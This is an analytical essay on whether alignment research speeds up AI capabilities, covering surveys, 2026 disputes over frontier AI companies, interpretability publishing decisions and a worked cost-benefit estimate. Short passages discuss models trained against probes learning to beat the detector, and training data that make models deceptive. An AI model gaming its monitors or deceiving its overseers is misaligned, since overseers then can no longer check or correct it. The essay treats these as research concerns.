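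Accusations of bias rarely settle an argument between two people, because each can accuse the other. The essay suggests comparing groups instead, such as researchers who first heard the units argument before joining an AI company and those who first heard it afterwards. If the second group accepted it much more often, that would suggest bias but not prove it, since people inside a company may also know things that outsiders don't. To test that, one could check whether the insiders had been better at predicting how the field would change.

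### What alignment researchers believe

The survey that *The case for a negative alignment tax* drew on provides some evidence about a group, though not of that kind. AE Studio, a for-profit company that does its own alignment research, ran it in spring 2024. The company recruited about 125 alignment researchers, almost all through a post on the forum LessWrong (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). For each respondent who had a grant at the time, it gave $40 to a charity.

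Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. About 70% disagreed that "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done", and 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research "are mutually exclusive goals". But when asked later in the survey to predict how the alignment community as a whole would answer, respondents expected it to treat the two kinds of work as incompatible.

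Berg and colleagues think researchers disagreed because capabilities research is moving so fast that alignment research can hardly speed it up. This explanation is close to the premise of the units argument, but respondents were not asked to give reasons for their answers to either statement. The company also had an interest in the answer. It wrote that the gap between predictions and answers was particularly interesting for its own research, and it later published the essay in favour of negative alignment taxes.

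A commenter on AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, which covers the same data, had abandoned the survey because they found it long and poorly worded. They expected that those who finished it were mostly junior people who valued their time less. AE Studio replied that the survey took about 15 minutes, that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work, and that about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta took part, and 18% of respondents said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. But most respondents were under 30, and two found the capabilities questions unclear. *The case for a negative alignment tax* describes the sample as "over one hundred grant-funded alignment researchers", although the donations, $3,720 in all, cover only 93.

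The answers can't show whether respondents were biased. Well-informed researchers would reject the first statement if alignment research does little to speed up AI, but researchers protecting their own projects would reject it too, because accepting it would mean that some of them should stop. More than 60% also supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, so most of them cared how fast AI arrives. But a person can want everybody else to slow down and still make an exception for their own work.

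The wrong predictions are just as ambiguous. Respondents may have kept permissive opinions to themselves because they thought colleagues would disapprove, which would fit the claim that the community rewards visible caution. Or the most cautious people may write the most. A better test would give researchers the same figures for a project, but tell half that the project was their own and half that it was a stranger's. If more people in the first group approved of the project, the difference would measure the bias.

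### The dispute over AI companies in 2026

Companies make the same argument on a larger scale when they say they have to build the most powerful models in order to make them safe. In 2026 several people with inside knowledge said publicly that this reasoning had gone wrong. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Their salaries evidently hadn't stopped them from believing that their employer's industry was dangerous. But they stayed, and pay could affect that decision more than it affects a person's opinion of the risk.

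Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he mostly blames competition, which pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. On this account, a company can make bad trades even if none of its researchers deceive themselves, because a company that makes better trades falls behind.

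In October, Yoshua Bengio, whose work on deep learning helped make today's AI possible, asked safety-minded staff to leave frontier AI companies. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, Bengio (2026) admits to motivated reasoning of his own. For years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find solutions in time, until ChatGPT changed his mind.

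Bengio grants that people have real reasons to stay at the companies, above all the information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argues that safety work there isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship. He says each American company believes it must get there first because only it will use the technology morally, and he rejects that belief. He also quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible. Their position is the "somebody else will do it anyway" defence from the counterfactual question, but they seem to have adopted it as an attitude without estimating any probability.

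His confession is useful evidence about how a leading scientist can fool himself, but it doesn't show that the people he is writing to are doing the same. He also has something to gain, since he runs LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safe AI, and says in the same article that it needs time and "people like you". The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

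Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a similar accusation later that month. According to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, had listed nine things Anthropic had done, including ordering $500 billion worth of computing power, letting Claude take over 26% of research and development tasks, and quietly changing its safety commitments. Calvin argued that if OpenAI had done the same, Anthropic's staff would have called it proof of greed.

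Amodei replied by listing decisions that had cost Anthropic money. The company had trained a Mythos-class model by February but didn't release it to the public until June, when its safeguards against cyberattacks were ready. Until then, only a few partners had access, which they used to strengthen their defences. Anthropic also turned away companies under Chinese control, as Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility*.

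A four-month delay is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety, and so against the accusation that safety is only a cover for making money. It doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, because sincere people can make real sacrifices for safety and still overestimate how much the world gains from having their company in the lead. Amodei has also called for a slowdown, while ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own development has been speeding up.

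The critics became more direct on 18 November, just before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) sets out three charges from the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement: that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the centre, described the danger as a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

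Soares and Geoffrey Irving, who once led OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models, signed the statement, along with the founders of other AI companies and an activist who wants AI built as fast as possible. Some of them would benefit if Anthropic did badly, and they disagree about almost everything else, so the number of signatures is weak evidence about whether Anthropic's estimate is wrong.

Even people with no stake in Anthropic and no other bias could disagree about it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". In his view, Anthropic looks good to people who think alignment is hard but achievable with the company's methods, and bad to people who think it is much harder.

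### Checks that anyone can use

The simplest check is to write the estimate down before the work starts. The instruction-following team would record which researchers it is counting, how likely a rival is to supply the alignment benefit and the commercial benefit, and a figure for each thing that has to go right. If a number changes after the product proves popular, somebody has to explain why. The team should also record how wrong each figure could be. If it multiplies four factors and could have overestimated each by 30%, its estimate should show about three times as much time gained as lost.

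The team should state in the record what would make it stop, in terms someone else could verify. It might agree to stop if the method makes the model more useful but no better at refusing, if the method has no effect on a larger model, or if a rival publishes something equivalent. A person who joins a company to influence it needs the same kind of list. One commenter on the post about excessive caution suggested that such a person keep asking what they are actually working on, whether they have argued for what they came to argue for, and whether colleagues are putting pressure on them. They can write down their answers every six months and compare them with the first set.

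Finding a reviewer with no stake is harder than it sounds. Colleagues depend on the same employer, and outside critics may be campaigning against the company or recruiting from it. A good reviewer's income and reputation don't depend on the answer. The team should give this person its list of factors with the numbers removed, ask them to fill in their own, and compare the two sets row by row. In the table above, that would reveal a ten-point difference in every row, whereas a reviewer who saw only the total might have found it reasonable.

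Calvin's comparison with OpenAI is also worth trying in private. A team can describe its project on one page, replace its own name with that of the rival it trusts least, and ask whether it would want that rival to go ahead. If its answer is different for the rival, the team should be able to point to a real difference, such as better safeguards. The comparison can also reveal excessive caution. Someone who would be glad to see another group do the project but won't do it themselves probably thinks it does more good than harm and is worried about being responsible for it.

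Another check requires no predictions about distant events. A forum post proposes crediting research with reducing AI risk only if it has some chance of doing so and if the market, governments and the prospect of status don't already reward it enough. The instruction-following method does badly on the second condition, since customers will pay for it. Making the model refuse reliably in situations that no customer will encounter does much better. A team that hopes to justify its project as safety work could start by asking how much time it spends on that part.

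## Choosing what to pursue and what to publish

Once a team has finished its estimate, it can publish everything, share the results only with people it trusts, wait to publish until the capabilities findings are common knowledge, change the project so that it advances capabilities less, or drop it for another project.

Publishing suits work whose alignment benefit far outweighs its boost to capabilities and that other people have to build on. It also suits newcomers, who have no trusted colleagues to share results with privately and need published work to get hired. Selective sharing suits established researchers with a result that a few dozen people could use for alignment and thousands could use for products. Waiting makes sense when companies will make the capabilities advance anyway and the alignment work that depends on it won't take long. Redesigning a project helps when its alignment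 benefit and its boost to capabilities come from different parts, as refusals and better obedience do in the instruction-following method. Dropping the project is best when the benefit only slightly outweighs the boost to capabilities and the team has something nearly as good to do instead.

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, is a good test case for these choices because researchers have argued about them in public since 2023 and there is now a record to check.

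### Hungry Hungry Hippos

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan described three ways interpretability research could advance capabilities. An attempt to make a network easier to understand might directly make it better, though they knew of no case. A finding might also give a capabilities researcher an idea. Hobbhahn and Chan had two examples of this, both papers whose authors confirmed that Anthropic's work on induction heads was a core motivation. Finally, a tool that shows whether a model has learned a concept might let engineers test their changes faster.

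An induction head is a part of a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that these heads are the main way models learn from their prompts. The first paper to build on this was *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a network layer called H3. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to compare every word with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Fu and colleagues wanted to replace most of the attention with state space models, which keep a running memory and need much less computation on long texts, but had been worse at predicting language.

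To find out why, they gave small models two toy tasks. One was to recall the symbol that had followed a special marker earlier in a sequence. The other, associative recall, was to find the value paired with a given key. S4D and Gated State Spaces are older state space models.

| Task | Guessing | S4D | Gated State Spaces | H3 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall what followed the marker | 5% | 35.6% | 6.8% | 100% | 100% |
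| Associative recall | 25% | 86.0% | 78.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

The older models couldn't reliably remember a particular symbol or compare symbols across the sequence, so Fu and colleagues designed H3 to do both. On ordinary text, H3 had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a transformer and 24.0 for the better of the older models. The weakness found with the toy tasks therefore explained most of the gap between that older model and the transformer.

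Interpretability deserves less credit for the more impressive result. A hybrid of H3 with two layers of attention scored 19.6, one point better than the transformer. But Gated State Spaces with two layers of attention scored 19.8, achieving four-fifths of that lead without H3's new design. Interpretability also did not contribute to the state space models themselves, or to the faster algorithm that made large versions practical.

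The second paper, *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023), extended the toy tasks, and its model matched a small transformer's performance using 20% less training computation. According to Guest and colleagues, its authors wrote that the work "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability, but they can't easily know whether they would have found inspiration elsewhere.

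### What lasted

At least one idea from these papers has survived in large models, though in 2023 it was still reasonable to say that none had. One part of H3, called a short convolution, blends information from the last few words. *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (2025) describes Mamba, a well-known later design, as combining H3's ideas with a standard kind of layer. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that transformers with eight billion parameters needed about 30% less training text to reach the same score on a knowledge test when similar layers were added. Two much larger open models, the 975-billion-parameter Inkling and Marin 535B, now contain short convolutions.

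However, the idea also had other sources. An earlier part of the same research, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), traces the component to H3 but also mentions Primer, a related design that an automated search produced in 2021, before the work on induction heads. Raschka also notes that Inkling's developers published no test of how much the convolutions help.

H3's original goal has been less successful. Allen-Zhu gave models five people's birth years and asked for one of them. With 500 words or word fragments of unrelated text mixed in, transformers were at least 99.5% accurate, while the accuracy of models without attention was as low as 72.5%. Four years earlier, H3 had scored almost perfectly on toy tests of the same skill.

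If interpretability supplied a quarter of what made H3 work, and H3 supplied a quarter of the reason developers now use short convolutions, then interpretability deserves credit for about two of the 30 percentage points saved. Those shares are guesses, but interpretability deserves some of the credit, though far less than all of it.

### Whether success would change the record

Hobbhahn and Chan thought there were so few examples because interpretability wasn't yet good enough to help with much. They expected its usefulness for alignment and for capabilities to grow together.

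One researcher said that alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without any training, that was about as good as GPT-2. People found today's designs mostly by guesswork, so anyone with that much understanding could probably improve them enormously. A commenter compared this to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide into separate branches for reactors and bombs.

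If they are right, we can learn almost nothing about the ratio from the lack of trouble so far. A field that has produced a hundredth of a unit each of alignment and capabilities has the same ratio as one that has produced a hundred units of each, but nobody can measure the ratio when both amounts are so close to zero. Hobbhahn and Chan add that a few findings do most of the good and harm, so five minor papers that caused no trouble don't show that a major one would be safe.

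Others doubt that interpretability is special. One commenter argued that improving a network's performance is hard even for the many people who are trying, so people who aren't trying will rarely manage it. AI safety researcher Stephen Casper pointed out that many methods for making networks easier to understand make them perform worse. Even a large boost to capabilities might be tolerable if it led companies to build models that were more efficient and easier to understand. But Hobbhahn and Chan expected engineers to modify such models by trial and error until nobody understood them anymore.

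### Interpretability in training

By 2026 researchers were using interpretability to train models, which provides an early test of the prediction. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations, or confident false claims, in the open model Gemma 3 12B. A stronger model with web search labelled claims in Gemma's answers as true or false. The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict those labels. When a probe flagged a claim, the system asked Gemma to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes scored Gemma's replies, and reinforcement learning rewarded the replies that scored well.

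Gemma hallucinated 58% less with the probes running and the best of 32 attempted corrections chosen each time. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model itself making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text as Gemma wrote, which improved what it wrote next, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Each reward cost about a ninetieth as much as asking the stronger model. Scores on standard benchmarks held steady, so the method made Gemma more reliable without making it noticeably more capable. But customers pay for reliability, and cheap rewards let engineers iterate faster, which was one of the three routes Hobbhahn and Chan described.

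This kind of training also carries a risk that they had called leaking the alignment test set. If developers train a model against a lie detector, the model may learn to beat the detector, making it useless for checking that model. Prasad and colleagues partly guarded against this by having the probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's replies. The new model couldn't earn rewards by changing its own internal activity, though it could still learn to write corrections that scored well on the probes without being right. Goodfire, the company that did the work, warns that attempts to block what a model would learn from its data eventually fail because the model finds another way to express it.

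Other groups are working in the same direction. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) reports that a grader built on readable internal features aligned models better than conventional graders did. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* reports that Goodfire announced $150 million in new funding, at a $1.25 billion valuation, together with its plan to shape training. With that much money available, another group would probably soon do whatever one small team leaves undone, which reduces both the harm and the benefit of publishing.

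### Secrecy and its costs

Hobbhahn and Chan recommend choosing an audience for each result. The smallest audience is a few trusted people who read a private document. The next is the readers of forums such as LessWrong, an unusually large share of whom care about alignment. A public preprint reaches more people, and a major conference reaches more still, most of whom want better models. A post that goes viral can reach a wide audience without going through the steps in between. They advise caution by default, because publication can't be undone, and the most caution for basic insights into how networks work. They consider it very safe to publish another example of a known finding, and they tell beginners without a mentor not to worry.

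They also counted probes among the safer subjects, because detection methods seldom lead to new designs. Three years later, Prasad and colleagues had turned probes into a training method. A team therefore can't judge how safe a result is by its type alone.

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares proposed a network of researchers from many organisations who would share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learned to advance capabilities. He thought interpretability was still far from dangerous insights and that secrecy would slow the field's growth. But he expected the field to find major capabilities improvements before it learned enough to save anyone, so it would have to stop sharing its work openly at some point. He also thought it was much more important to keep capabilities research private where it was being shared openly.

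In the best reply under his post, a commenter argues that a small group can keep interpretability work secret without losing much if it depends on one great insight, but not if it depends on good software, which needs thousands of users to complain, fix errors and add features. The commenter would accept capabilities being six months further along in five years if everyone could then look inside their models.

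In 2018, Soares's own institute stopped publishing most of its research by default, and its staff were guarded even in conversation with other alignment researchers. *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, a 2023 post by a forum user called 307th, quotes a later admission from inside the institute that "we were overly cautious" and should have shared more. The staff had feared that their way of thinking would spread to OpenAI, but didn't have enough evidence that it would.

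### Choosing a project, or waiting

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, told Hobbhahn and Chan that choosing what to work on matters more than deciding whether to publish it. He said that if publishing a result would do net harm, the team should probably have worked on something else. He wants the field to give people status for understanding models rather than for improving them. He would ask whether a result directly helps a capabilities researcher without teaching anyone much about how models work. He would ignore vaguer effects because tracking them leads to paralysis. Casper similarly advised avoiding work that is too risky to publish.

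Their advice works best for people who can predict what they will find. The researchers who studied induction heads were trying to explain how models learn from prompts, and they would easily have passed Nanda's test.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, has a policy of not publishing ideas that would matter a great deal if true and that people would have to discover on the way to AGI. Somebody else will eventually publish them, and he can then write openly about the alignment work that depends on them.

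Waiting to publish can leave researchers too little time if the alignment work is slow. Suppose AGI is eight years away, companies will find the idea in five, and publishing it now would bring AGI a year closer. Researchers would have seven years for the alignment work if the idea were published now, and three if it stayed private until companies found it.

| Alignment work that depends on the idea | Publish now | Wait |
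|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Finished in time | Finished in time, and AGI comes a year later |
| 5 years | Finished in time | Two years late |
| 9 years | Two years late | Six years late, though AGI comes a year later |

Waiting is clearly better only in the first row. Byrnes would keep thinking about the idea in private, which gives the work a head start, but one person's head start helps little if the work needs a large team.

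### What withdrawal costs

In *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, 307th argues that people who worry about AI do more harm by holding back than by taking part. 307th distinguishes individual withdrawal, in which worried people stay out of AI companies or don't publish, from government limits on everyone and agreements among companies. Individual withdrawal affects only the people who care about the risk, so everyone else carries on.

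On this view, the companies end up with less careful staff, who hire fewer alignment researchers and don't read their work. The researchers who remain lose access to computing power and the newest models. Warnings also become less credible, because governments listen to people who have built AI. The best-known public statement on extinction risk listed famous AI scientists first, and their standing came from advancing capabilities.

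The post doesn't estimate how much time withdrawal would gain. At 2025 headcounts, if 1,000 of the world's 550,000 capabilities workers left for ten years, AGI would come about a week later. That week would give 600 alignment researchers 11 extra person-years. If the departures eliminated even two full-time alignment jobs over the decade, they would do more harm than good. But if the people who left were 20 times as influential as the average worker, AGI would come more than four months later, and the departures would be worth it unless they eliminated at least 22 alignment jobs.

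Byrnes agreed that many of these downsides are real but objected to any blanket policy. Leaving a company doesn't mean giving up on safety, as Benton's move from Anthropic to METR shows. People who leave may also be more credible than those who stay, since their salary no longer depends on the company.

### Who applies the result

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that no technical result is safe in itself. An obedient model will help its owner build something dangerous, a truthful one will answer questions about how to do it, and a tool for understanding networks will help whoever has it build the next network faster. Critch wants technical staff to work out who will receive their results and what those people will do with them. The research on induction heads, for example, helped both people who wanted to understand models and people who wanted a more efficient replacement for attention,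 so judging it required predicting who would read it.

Guest and colleagues call one version of this the relative progress problem, which arises when alignment work advances capabilities more than it advances safeguards. They suspect that accidental capabilities insights are a small part of the problem, since so many people already look for such insights on purpose. They recommend that funders ask applicants to explain in detail why a project reduces risk in particular, and then have outside experts challenge the explanation. Funders could also restrict dual-use findings to people who are building safeguards, perhaps with help from a national AI safety institute. Guest and colleagues warn that this will often be a mistake, because outsiders can't check or build on findings they can't see.

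They also describe a "dangerous valley", in which a method makes a model safe enough for a company to release but not safe enough for everyone else. Suppose a release would earn a company $50 million, and an accident would cost the company $1 billion and society $100 billion. The company will release the model once the chance of an accident falls below 5%. If a new method cuts that chance from 10% to 2%, the company releases the model, and society takes on an expected loss of $2 billion that it would have avoided without the method. A team whose method will go to such a company should therefore ask what the company will do if the method works only fairly well, not just if it works perfectly.

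### One project from start to finish

Suppose five researchers spend a year on a tool that predicts what a model will learn from each piece of training data. They want to use it to remove data that make a model deceptive, but any developer could use it to choose data that make a model more capable.

They train one model with the tool and one without. The model trained with the tool deceives less on a test they hadn't used before and scores slightly higher in general ability. They judge each improvement to be worth between 5 and 20 years of an average researcher's work, so this is a one-for-one project. Next they estimate how many people work on alignment and on capabilities, whether the tool addresses anything that is slowing alignment research, and what others would have done anyway.

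The effective size of the capabilities field is the hardest input to estimate. The team's high estimate is about 400,000 people worldwide. Its low estimate is the equivalent of 1,000 people, which assumes that only ten people do comparable work on training data and that there is a 1% chance their problem is delaying AGI. In the last column, one input varies at a time while the others stay at their middle values.

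| Input | Range | Middle value | Time gained ÷ time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment progress, in person-years | 5–20 | 10 | 10–40 |
| Alignment researchers | 400–900 | 600 | 13–30 |
| Chance that it still works on much stronger systems and was holding alignment up | 10–40% | 20% | 10–40 |
| Chance that nobody else supplies the alignment benefit | 40–90% | 60% | 13–30 |
| Capabilities progress, in person-years | 5–20 | 10 | 10–40 |
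| Effective size of the capabilities field | 1,000–400,000 | 20,000 | 1–400 |
| Chance that nobody else supplies the capabilities benefit | 10–40% | 20% | 10–40 |

With the middle values, the project gains 17.5 hours on alignment and brings AGI 53 minutes closer, a ratio of about 20. If the team was 30% too optimistic about four of the inputs, the ratio falls to 7, and the project still passes. The effective size of the capabilities field is the only input that can bring the ratio down to break-even by itself.

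The team then compares its options. It guesses that a closed network would keep half of the alignment benefit and a tenth of the leak. Openly publishing a narrower tool that only detects data about deception would keep 70% of the benefit and a fifth of the leak. Waiting until companies have built such a tool themselves would keep 40% of the benefit and cause no leak. The team could also drop the project and switch to ordinary alignment work that is worth five person-years and leaks nothing. The table gives the hours gained minus the hours lost.

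| Option | Field of 1,000 | Field of 20,000 | Field of 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 0 | 16.7 | 17.5 |
| Share within a closed network | 7.0 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| Publish the narrower tool | 8.8 | 12.1 | 12.3 |
| Wait | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Do ordinary alignment work instead | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

Publishing everything is best if the effective field is larger than about 2,700 people, and the narrower tool is best below that. The closed network does badly because the team expects it to lose half of the benefit. With a field of 20,000 people, the closed network would beat the narrower tool if it kept at least 70% of the benefit.

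A team that considers all three field sizes equally likely would expect nearly the same result from publishing everything (11.4 hours) as from publishing the narrower tool (11.1). Before deciding, it should find out whether a lack of better training data is delaying more powerful AI, for example by asking people who train large models what limits them. If it still can't tell, it should publish the narrower tool first, because it can release the rest later but can't take back what it has published.
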